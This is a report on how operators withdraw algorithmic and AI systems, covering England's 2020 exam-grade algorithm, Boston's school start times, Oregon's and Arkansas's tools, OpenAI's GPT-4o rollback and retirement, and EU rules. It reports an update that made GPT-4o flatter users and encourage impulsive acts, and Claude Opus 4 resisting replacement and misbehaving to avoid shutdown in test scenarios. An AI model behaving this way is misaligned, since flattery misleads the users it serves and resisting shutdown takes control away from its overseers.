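Most of this advice applies before launch, which makes sense because half of the 61 systems were already in use when agencies stopped them, and some had done serious damage by then. But none of the ten explains how to withdraw a system that people have come to depend on. Johnson and colleagues come closer by advising operators to limit dependencies and to plan and budget for a fallback. Few organisations seem to prepare for the decision to withdraw. Most practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to abandon a project.

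## Four withdrawals in detail: exam grades, school start times, child protection, home care

Lists of cancelled systems record why operators stopped using them, but include little about what replaced them or what happened to the people already assessed. Courts, reporters and researchers have documented both in four cases. The Boston case belongs here because it involved a school district, a computer-designed plan and angry parents. It is not strictly a withdrawal, since the city dropped the plan before it took effect.

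### England's exam grades, 2020

When the pandemic closed England's schools in March 2020, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A-levels, which students take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to rank the students in each subject and estimate the grade each would most likely have achieved (Ofqual, *Executive summary*, 2020).

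The teachers' grades were generous compared with earlier results, so an algorithm adjusted them to keep national results close to those of previous years. Roughly, it took the spread of grades a school had achieved in the past and assigned those grades to its current students in the order their teacher had ranked them. If one student in ten at a school usually got an A in chemistry, the top two in a class of 20 could expect an A, and the third could expect a lower grade even if the teacher had given that student an A. In very small classes, the past results were too unreliable to use, so the teacher's grades stood.

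Students received their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of A-level grades and raised 2.2%. Research Professional News (2020) reported that most reductions were by a single grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Ofqual's figures by student imply that about two-thirds of the 274,566 students had at least one grade lowered.

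*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias named after the protesters' chant, argues that it was unfair to make individual grades follow a school's past results so closely, because a grade is supposed to reflect what one student achieved. The paper considers it reasonable, however, to correct for a school whose teachers had always been too optimistic.

Three days before the results, *A-Levels 2020* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, objected that the appeal rules were too narrow and argued that any student with convincing evidence should be able to challenge an unfair grade. Students protested after the results, and on 17 August the government backed down. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the inconsistencies were too large for an appeals process to resolve, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students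 get teacher-assessed grades*. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, apologised and announced that each student would receive the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

The regulator therefore replaced every disputed grade four days after issuing it. The change left no student worse off, but it inflated grades. Compared with 2019, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points. The number of students with the top grade, A*, in all their subjects nearly doubled, from 7,688 to 14,568.

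The change also affected types of school differently.

| Share of A-level grades at A or above | 2019 exams | Algorithm, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (a type of state school) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

The algorithm helped private schools more than the others in the table, largely because they have more tiny classes. It left about 8% of their entries unadjusted for this reason, compared with 0.6% at sixth form colleges. Scrapping the algorithm gave students back the grades their teachers had chosen, but the gap in top grades between these two kinds of school grew further, from 27 points to 29. Ofqual's explanation is that private schools have more students near the top of the scale, so a general rise in grades shows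 up there. At grade C, further education colleges gained about twice as much as private schools.

Ofqual later compared grades in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, with results from a national test that some of the same students had taken. The algorithm's GCSE grades, which were never issued because the reversal came first, agreed with the test about as well as real exam grades had in 2019. The final grades agreed slightly less well and were more generous. The differences were small, and only one, for high grades in English, was statistically significant. The comparison supports Ofqual's view that the algorithm was sound on average, but it doesn't show that the algorithm treated strong students at weak schools fairly, which is what people were protesting about.

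University places were harder to restore than grades, because Ofqual could reissue every grade at once but could not add places to full courses. On results day, Ucas, the admissions service, reported a record number of disadvantaged young people heading to university, so the algorithm had not reduced that group's numbers overall. But a student who lost an offer on 13 August and regained the grade on 17 August needed a place that the university might have given to someone else. With the higher grades, unusually many students had also met the conditions of their offers.

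### The algorithmic imprint

British exam boards also set A-levels abroad. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied what happened in Bangladesh. They coined the term "algorithmic imprint" for effects that outlast an algorithm's use. From July 2021 they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them in Dhaka, and spoke to most participants twice.

The exam board Cambridge International also asked Bangladeshi schools to give each student a grade based on past work and to rank students without ties. Neither suited how students there prepare. Many do little until the last month or two before the exam and then study intensively, so their earlier work is a poor guide to their results. Only a minority of the schools kept rigorous records of that work. Schools improvised with mock exams, and some students copied from the published answer keys because they considered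 the whole exercise unfair. Teachers usually mark mocks harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would correct for this by raising the grades. The board did not explain its procedure until about 31 July, six weeks after the teachers' deadline.

The results came out on 11 August. Students protested, and many blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls in two hours. On 17 August the board withdrew the grades worldwide and promised that nobody would get less than the teacher's grade. All 33 students in the study kept their grades or got better ones.

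Yet nobody regraded the students. The teachers had chosen their grades while also ranking students in a strict order that only the algorithm needed, and every teacher said they would have graded differently without it. A teacher who thinks two students are equally good, but has to rank one below the other, may give the lower one a lower grade to make the ranking look consistent. That grade still stood after the algorithm was withdrawn, which one teacher called "the ghost of the algorithm".

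Ehsan and colleagues look for an algorithm's imprint in the data and routines that people set up to feed it, in relationships such as the one between teachers and students, and in how individuals feel about what happened to them. Students whose grades improved still described a sense of injustice. The teachers had done much unpaid work for a procedure the board then abandoned.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the second interviews, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint and asked people to think about their experience in those terms, so it isn't surprising that many found the idea helpful. The teachers' account of the ranking is more persuasive because it describes something they did. But it doesn't show how many grades would have changed or by how much, and the teachers were recalling decisions made at least a year earlier.

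England and Cambridge International could both switch to teachers' grades within days only because teachers had been required to submit them for the algorithms, so the grades they fell back on were also the algorithms' imprint. An operator that falls back on data collected for an old system will usually carry some of that system's assumptions into the new decisions. The same can happen with AI models. Ehsan and colleagues point out that when Facebook stopped using its facial recognition system, models trained on the data remained.

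### Boston's school start times, 2017

Boston's schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them each morning. The district set most of the times in 1990 and planned to rotate them every five years, but it never did. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that, as a result, almost three-quarters of high school students started before 8:00 a.m., which is bad for teenagers' sleep and health. It also reports that elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, and that 33% of elementary pupils finished after 4:00 p.m., which in winter can mean going home in the dark.

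The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a district competition to design better bus routes, and then extended their program to choose start times. For any set of times, the program estimated the cost of the buses and scored the times against goals the district had drawn from public consultation: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children, priority for schools with many special education pupils, and bus savings to spend in classrooms, all distributed fairly across the city. The researchers examined tens of thousands of compromises among these goals. The one the district chose would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

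The district published the new times on 7 December 2017, according to GBH's *Boston's New School Start Times* (2017). They changed the hours of 84% of schools, and some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that more than 8,000 people signed a petition and about 80 testified against the schedule. Parents expected to pay for more after-school care or to manage three different bus times. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, cancelled the plan fifteen days after it was published, on 22 December. He wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017).

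The same day, the Boston Globe ran an opinion piece against blaming the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that he helped write the piece and then heard from the designers, who told him he didn't have the whole story. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15% of pupils were white. The old start times had mostly disadvantaged lower-income families, and the program was designed to correct this. Ito came to think that most people would have preferred the new schedule if they had understood its aims.

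Following the goals is only a partial defence. The goals measured how many pupils would start or finish at a good time, but not how far each family's day would move. Ito writes that the team could have added limits to prevent extreme cases, such as schools that ended at 1:30. Goodman makes a similar point, but adds that a plan that stayed closer to the existing times would have been less equal, because those times were unequal.

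It is also less clear than the photograph suggests who would have gained. Under the old times, Route Fifty (2019) reported, 10% of white pupils and 30% of Black pupils started before 8:00. According to Goodman, the district's analysis found that about 54% of each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, more than before in every group. QUEST's *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, from a Boston parents' group, introduces what seems to be the same analysis but reports that every group would have lost places in that hour. In both accounts the plan treats the groups alike, but they disagree about whether it would have made them equally better or equally worse off. The local branch of the NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' committee opposed the plan because poorer households would find it harder to rearrange work and childcare.

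By cancelling, the city gave up as much as $15 million in savings by Goodman's account, or $18 million by the designers'. The district kept the new bus routes, which had taken 50 buses off the road and saved up to $5 million a year. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, later confirmed that the start times had not changed, although the goals remained official policy. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the plan as delayed, but the high school students who had started before 8:00 continued to do so.

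### Oregon's child-protection tool, 2022

People in Oregon who suspect child abuse can call a state hotline, where staff decide whether to send a social worker. From 2018, a program called the Safety at Screening Tool gave each report a score to help them decide. A high score meant that the child was more likely to be investigated or enter foster care later. The state had modelled it on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but used only its own child welfare records and added a statistical correction for racial bias.

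In April 2022 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the Pennsylvania tool. It drew on Carnegie Mellon University research which found that the tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that on 19 May Oregon's deputy director of human services, Lacey Andresen, told staff by email that they would stop using their own tool at the end of June. Oregon therefore stopped using its tool at least two months after the AP investigation, not two weeks after it, as Johnson and colleagues write.

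The journalists' story more likely hastened or shaped the announcement than caused the change, though this is a guess because the department gave no details. A department spokesman said officials had long been considering a change to the process, and an agency doesn't usually choose a new statewide method in three or four weeks. The replacement, a checklist-like method called Structured Decision Making that many other states use, could not work with the algorithm. The spokesman declined to explain the decision further. Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, had contacted the department after the story and thanked it for taking his concerns about racial bias seriously.

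Hotline staff had been making the final decisions all along, so they could continue to answer calls on 1 July without a score. Ho and Burke mention no review of families whom the state had investigated during the tool's four years, and such a review would have been hard. A high score was one influence on a worker's judgement, so a reviewer would have had to guess what the worker would have done without it. The tool had also arrived with a centralised hotline and many new staff. Oregon DHS's *Safety Along the Life of a Case* (2019) warned that the effect of any single change might be difficult to identify.

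For the same reason, nobody can easily tell whether ending the tool helped. Officials expected the new process to reduce racial disparities. To check, they would need investigation rates by race before and after June 2022, and some way to separate the effect of removing the tool from the effects of everything else that changed.

### Arkansas's home-care hours, 2016–2018

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for helpers who visit disabled people at home to wash, dress and feed them. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began calculating the hours with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment.

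The algorithm affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). Some received more help and others less. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients, reported that about 100 people had come to the organisation in a year. Most had previously received at least 40 hours of help a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. They were a self-selected group, and the department had published no figures on who gained or lost. Senior officials had testified that they did not understand the algorithm, so a recipient who asked why their hours were cut was unlikely to get a useful answer.

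The recipients' legal challenge was slow. One recipient, Ledgerwood, got a cut overturned at an administrative hearing, but this changed nothing for anyone else. On 26 January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court. Twelve days later the judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from reducing those seven people's hours. He did not bar the algorithm's use for everyone until 14 May 2018, more than two years after it was introduced. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, he did so because the department had not properly told the public how significant the change was when it adopted the rule. His reason did not concern whether the cuts were fair, and the department could use the algorithm again if it repeated that step correctly.

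The obvious fallback for Arkansas was to let nurses allocate the hours, but the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reports that when state officials asked whether they could manage without the algorithm, a federal official replied that nurses could not use their discretion. The state was therefore allowed to use neither the nurses' discretion nor the formula, which a court had forbidden. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a history by the recipients' advocates, describes the old system as in effect through 2018, so the May ruling may not have ended it at once.

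Its replacement was a simpler algorithm that was harsher for some people. The old system had reduced people's hours, but the new one classified 30% of those on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The advocates say they warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. In 2023 three recipients settled a lawsuit over their right to appeal before losing care. They and their lawyers received a total of $460,000, and the state agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 members, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements in lawsuit* (2023).

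That money seems to have been for cuts under the original algorithm's successor, though it is sometimes taken as compensation for the original. One of the three, Jacquelyn Dearmore, had also gone to court over an earlier cut, from 33 hours a week to 24, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. The 2018 ruling stopped future use of the formula, but it did not order the state to pay the thousands of people who had gone without help since 2016.

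### Undoing past decisions

England corrected every grade, Arkansas compensated almost nobody, and Oregon apparently did not review its past decisions. The governments' willingness to remedy past decisions explains part of the difference. The English students were numerous and articulate and appeared on television, whereas many of the Arkansans could not leave home without the help they had lost.

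Redress also depends on knowing what the decision would have been without the algorithm. England already had a second grade on file for every student, so correcting the results took one rule and a few days of data processing. In Arkansas, someone would have had to estimate how many hours of care a nurse would have awarded each person in 2016. Missed baths and meals couldn't be provided afterward, so money was the only possible remedy.

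San Francisco's school district could rerun old applications under different priorities and list the children who would have been assigned to a better school. But it couldn't give them those places without moving other children, who have done nothing wrong and may have friends there. It could offer money, tutoring or priority in a later transfer. It has far less reason to do so than Arkansas had, though, because San Francisco's algorithm mostly applied rules that the school board had openly adopted.

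An operator that expects to have to undo its AI system's decisions can prepare by also recording a decision from a human or the previous system for at least a sample of cases. This takes staff time, and the English case shows that the second decision isn't independent if it was made as an input to the AI system.

### Why some withdrawals were faster

The time a withdrawal takes consists of two delays, one while the operator decides to stop using the system and another while it finds a way to manage without it.

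| | From public complaint or exposure to decision | From decision to end of use | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 4 days | Almost none | Teachers' grades, already collected |
| Boston | 15 days | None, since the plan had not started | Start times largely set in 1990 |
| Oregon | 3 to 7 weeks | 6 weeks | Structured Decision Making |
| Arkansas | Over 15 months from the lawsuit | Up to 7 months | A simpler algorithm |
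| San Francisco | Several years | Almost 10 years, on the present timetable | A guaranteed neighbourhood school |

England moved quickly, perhaps because it had a fallback and a single batch of decisions that it could reverse. San Francisco, by contrast, has to assign new students every year, and buildings, buses and staff all depend on the result. This explanation fits the other cases less well.

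Boston's start times also involved buildings, buses and staff, but the district still reversed its decision in about two weeks. It only had to send a letter, because the old times were still in use. The closest parallel in San Francisco is the 2020 zone plan, which the district could postpone and finally drop without leaving any child unplaced. In both cities the existing system remained available as a fallback, which made the new plan easy to abandon and the old system hard to replace. Boston has not replaced its 1990 start times, nor has San Francisco replaced its assignment system.

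A district that runs buses can still change its start times. *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets*, which Delarue co-wrote, describes how San Francisco's schools adopted later start times and cut their bus costs with the help of optimisation tools. Delarue helped to design Boston's plan and has an interest in the method's success, but San Francisco did make the change while it was struggling to redraw its school assignments. New start times inconvenience some families, but they don't take away anyone's place at a popular school.

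Oregon's case weakens the part of the explanation about batches. Its tool scored new reports every day, so there was no single set of results to reverse, yet the state still ended it within weeks of the announcement. A usable fallback seems to have been enough. The Arkansas case shows that a fallback must also be permitted to be usable. The nurses who had set home care hours before 2016 still knew how to do it, but an outside authority ruled them out.

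Arkansas also differs in the first delay, which a fallback can't explain. The department defended its formula in court, so the seven recipients had to force a decision that the English government made for itself. A single batch probably matters here in a different way, by making it much easier for the people affected to organise. Hundreds of thousands of English students opened their results on the same morning and could compare them, while the Arkansans learned of their cuts at home, one assessment at a time.

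But San Francisco's families also get their results at about the same time each March, and they have never forced a reversal in four days. One reason is probably that most of them get their first choice. The other is that England could offer every student the better of two grades, which made nobody worse off on paper and left universities and later employers to deal with the grade inflation. A school district can't offer every child the better of two schools, because the popular one has limited seats.

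## Company records: rolling back and retiring AI models

Unlike a school district with a fixed number of seats, an AI company can let one person keep the old model while another uses the new one, as long as it has enough computers to run both. It can also act alone and within hours. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reversed itself twice on GPT-4o in 2025. In April it rolled back an update that had made the model flatter people. In August it withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back after users objected strongly.

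### The flattering update

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, measures called reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each useful-looking alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

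Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The automated tests generally looked good, but none of them measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A small group of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

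The failure of the user trial is troubling because a small live trial is supposed to catch what simulations miss. This trial measured whether people liked the answers, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that made the answers too easy to like. San Francisco's first-choice rates had a similar limitation.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds". By Sunday, feedback and internal data had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they rewrote the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended five days after the first release.

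OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI wrote this account within a week of the rollback, so it shows only what the company intended to do. The account also mentions no attempt to find people who had acted on the model's advice. Any angry message that someone sent with the model's encouragement would remain after the rollback, as part of the algorithmic imprint.

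### Other reversals

OpenAI's release notes record two smaller reversals. In July 2026, Meta withdrew an AI feature from Instagram. Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* reports that Meta admitted it had "missed the mark", and Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* cites privacy concerns.

| What the company reversed | Trigger | Time until reversal |
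|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal data | 5 days |
| Update to o4-mini, another OpenAI model, June 2025 | Automated monitoring flagged more content | Less than a week |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users' protest | 1 day to the promise, 5 days to the full return |
| Cut in GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time, January 2026 | OpenAI found that it had made the cut by mistake | 25 days |
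| Instagram feature, July 2026 | Public criticism | Within 4 days |

By August 2026, such retreats were common enough that *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) treated them as an industry habit.

The thinking-time error lasted longest, although correcting it only meant restoring a setting. The model spent less time thinking than before for users who had chosen the Extended setting, which is hard to notice from a single reply. So the time a reversal takes can depend more on how visible the fault is than on how hard it is to fix. The table includes only publicly disclosed reversals. OpenAI mentioned the o4-mini rollback in one sentence, without which few outsiders would know about it.

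### The withdrawal that users fought

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5. As each ChatGPT account received the new model, it lost GPT-4o and seven others. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old conversations would reopen with the nearest GPT-5 model. To spare people a confusing menu of models, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a *router*, which picks a model to suit each question. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, traced users' anger to the router. Experienced users had reason to dislike it because they could no longer predict which model would answer.

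The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the Plus plan. By 12 August all paying customers had it in their menus, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat reported. The offer excluded people on the free plan. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates Altman's announcement to Sunday 10 August, but Willison copied the Reddit comment minutes after it appeared on the 8th.

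Users who got GPT-4o back did not get quite the same service. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the service could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. People who relied on GPT-4o for comfort could therefore find another model answering at the moments they cared about most.

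On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fifteen days was not much notice, although Altman had warned the previous August that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep the model.

If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, it includes everyone on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could was higher. Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is many people, since Willison put its weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of the model.

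### What people said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had named their companions and did not believe another model could replace them. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had spent months learning how to get good creative work from the model and lost the benefit of that effort overnight. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments and quotes similar grief in both languages, along with ordinary complaints about performance.

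Lai also tried to explain how private losses became a public campaign. Of the posts that described the change in coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained demands about rights or choice, compared with 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this as suggestive because only 31 posts used such words. The wording itself may also explain part of the link, since calling a change "forced" already comes close to complaining about rights.

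Wu followed the campaign for longer and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, up to the end of March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to the model, and only 1% wanted compensation. Many campaigners, then, objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to the decision itself, and many San Francisco parents felt the same way about the lottery.

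Both studies describe campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general, and a few prolific accounts can account for a large share of the posts counted. Wu sorted the posts with an AI model, GPT-4o mini, and checked only its labels for the reasons, using a sample of 200 posts.

The protest can also count against the model. Before launching GPT-5, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff later called the model "insufficiently aligned". VentureBeat describes the view that the campaign was itself a symptom, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, disputes the campaigners' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy, and interprets the campaign as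 grief over a broken attachment.

This argument has some merit. A product that makes people dependent will have passionate defenders, so a strong protest doesn't prove that the product was good for them. But if every objection counts as a symptom of dependence, no user could give the company a reason to reconsider. The argument also applies much less well to people who used GPT-4o for creative work. Researchers would need to know how heavy users fared before and after losing the model to settle the question, and posts on X can't show that. Even if OpenAI was right to retire GPT-4o, users' dependence on a model for emotional support is a reason to give them more time and help rather than remove it overnight.

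### Notice periods and preserved models

Companies mostly write their retirement rules for developers, whose software sends requests to a model through a connection called an *API*. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*.

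| Model | Service | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's API | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's API | January 2027 | 60 days |

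OpenAI has given ChatGPT's users more notice since the GPT-4o episode, but it has published a minimum notice period only for developers, and even they can't fully rely on it. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down two dated versions of GPT-4o in the API three months later. Its own rule appears to require six months, and it cited no safety or compliance reason. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown comes "without required notice". Anthropic has kept to its rule but barely exceeded it, and every model for which it announced a retirement date in 2026 got 60 to 62 days' notice.

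Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) goes further, promising to preserve the *weights* of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. The weights are the very large set of numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the steps as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies. Anthropic still withdraws older models from public use because, it explains, the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number.

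Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in the Claude app, and developers can request access. Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised continued access to other retired models.

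Some of Anthropic's reasons have no counterpart in a school district. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when it had no other options, it misbehaved to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks models may have interests of their own, though it considers this speculative. It therefore interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without committing to act on them. Anthropic concedes that an interview's setting can bias the answers, so they are weak evidence of what, if anything, a model wants.

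### Why a model can return in a day and products still break

Users of a *hosted* model send text to the company's servers and get text back, so they never hold the model's weights. To roll back, the company loads the older weights and directs requests to them. This takes hours instead of months because nobody has to train or build anything. The company must still have the old weights, software that can run them, and enough spare hardware. OpenAI had all of these when it rolled back a model in April 2025, and it still spread the change over a day to keep the service stable.

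People who built products on the model may have more to do. Suppose a clinic's booking program requests a date from a model and copies the reply into a calendar. A newer model may be better at conversation, but if it adds a friendly sentence before the date, the program will fail. Developers can avoid silent updates by choosing a *snapshot*, a dated version that stays fixed until the company shuts it down, instead of a name that always leads to the latest version. But Wu notes that OpenAI never released a snapshot of the later GPT-4o that people knew from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the "latest" version from the API in February 2026, so the newest GPT-4o available to developers is from November 2024.

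When a model is retired, every developer still using it has to move to another. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Some may also have to change their code. For example, the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts requests that include a setting called temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are. OpenAI also shuts down *fine-tuned* models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, on the same day as the model they are based on. A customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it on 14 January 2027. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs eight days earlier, so by then the customer will not be able to rebuild it there on a newer model.

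Some cloud companies that resell models set their own retirement dates. In mid-2025, Microsoft warned customers that some of the OpenAI models it hosted had a retirement date but no deprecation period before it.

Withdrawal works differently for *open-weight* models, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. If it found a dangerous fault in one, it could take down its own download page and publish a corrected version, but it could not delete the copies on other people's machines or make anyone update them. After the April rollback, Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that "you can't roll these things back" if a model is open source. That is true of the developer, but each organisation that runs a copy can still return to an earlier version, so withdrawing a model requires every operator to decide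 separately.

Publishing a model's weights benefits people attached to it, since no company can take away a copy they hold. Some #keep4o campaigners asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. That would have met their demand permanently, but OpenAI could not have fixed the model's faults in other people's copies or withdrawn them. A company that preserves the weights privately, as Anthropic does, can still bring a model back or withdraw it, but the choice stays with the company.

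### Quick decisions, made in private

San Francisco has spent eight years trying to replace its school assignment system, while OpenAI replaced a faulty model in a day. The difference is only partly due to technology. Both the district and OpenAI had a working older version, but OpenAI only wanted to restore its version and needed nobody's consent, while the district wanted a new system and needed agreement from a board and, in practice, from many parents.

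The same freedom let OpenAI remove GPT-4o without warning in August. A San Francisco parent could read the proposals, speak at a hearing and vote against a board member, but ChatGPT's users learned of testers' doubts about the April update only when OpenAI chose to publish them after the rollback. Users' main leverage was to complain in public or, if they paid, cancel their subscriptions.

In general, groups that paid more kept GPT-4o for longer. Free users lost it in August 2025, and individual subscribers kept it until February 2026. Business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers still have older versions until January 2027, and some may be able to buy dedicated capacity after that. A longer transition for businesses is defensible, since they have products to rebuild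 and customers of their own. But the people in Lai's study who had lost what they saw as a friend also had to adjust, and some of them were on the free plan or had only a few days to find out whether the model would return.

People who are affected by a model but aren't its customers have even less influence. Johnson and colleagues' distinction between users and subjects applies here. If an employer's software uses a hosted model to score job applications, and an update makes the scores less fair, the applicants have no thumbs-down button and no subscription to cancel. Their rejections don't appear in the feedback that alerted OpenAI in April 2025. Unless a law gives them a right to know, they depend on the employer to notice the change. When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, it emails the customers who use it, but neither company's notice policy requires those customers to tell the applicants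 the model scored.

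## Laws and court rulings: who can order an AI system withdrawn

A regulator or a court can sometimes order an AI system withdrawn, but a job applicant who thinks it scored her unfairly cannot. As of December 2026, European regulators have the widest powers to do this, although most of the rules they would enforce do not apply yet. In the United States, federal agencies must stop using some of their own AI systems if those systems lack safeguards, while companies answer mainly to consumer-protection law. Nearly all of these routes require someone to show that an operator has broken a rule, which San Francisco's school board did not have to do.

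### "Withdrawal" and "recall" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could cause. Article 3 defines a *withdrawal* as any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A *recall* applies to a system that deployers have already received, and is any measure to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

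Under EU law, if a regulator orders the withdrawal of a hiring program, its maker must stop supplying it, but employers who already have it can keep using it unless it is recalled. San Francisco wants to stop using a system that already makes decisions, which is closer to a recall than a withdrawal.

The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A school district that writes and runs its own assignment software would be both.

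### Strong powers with few rules to enforce

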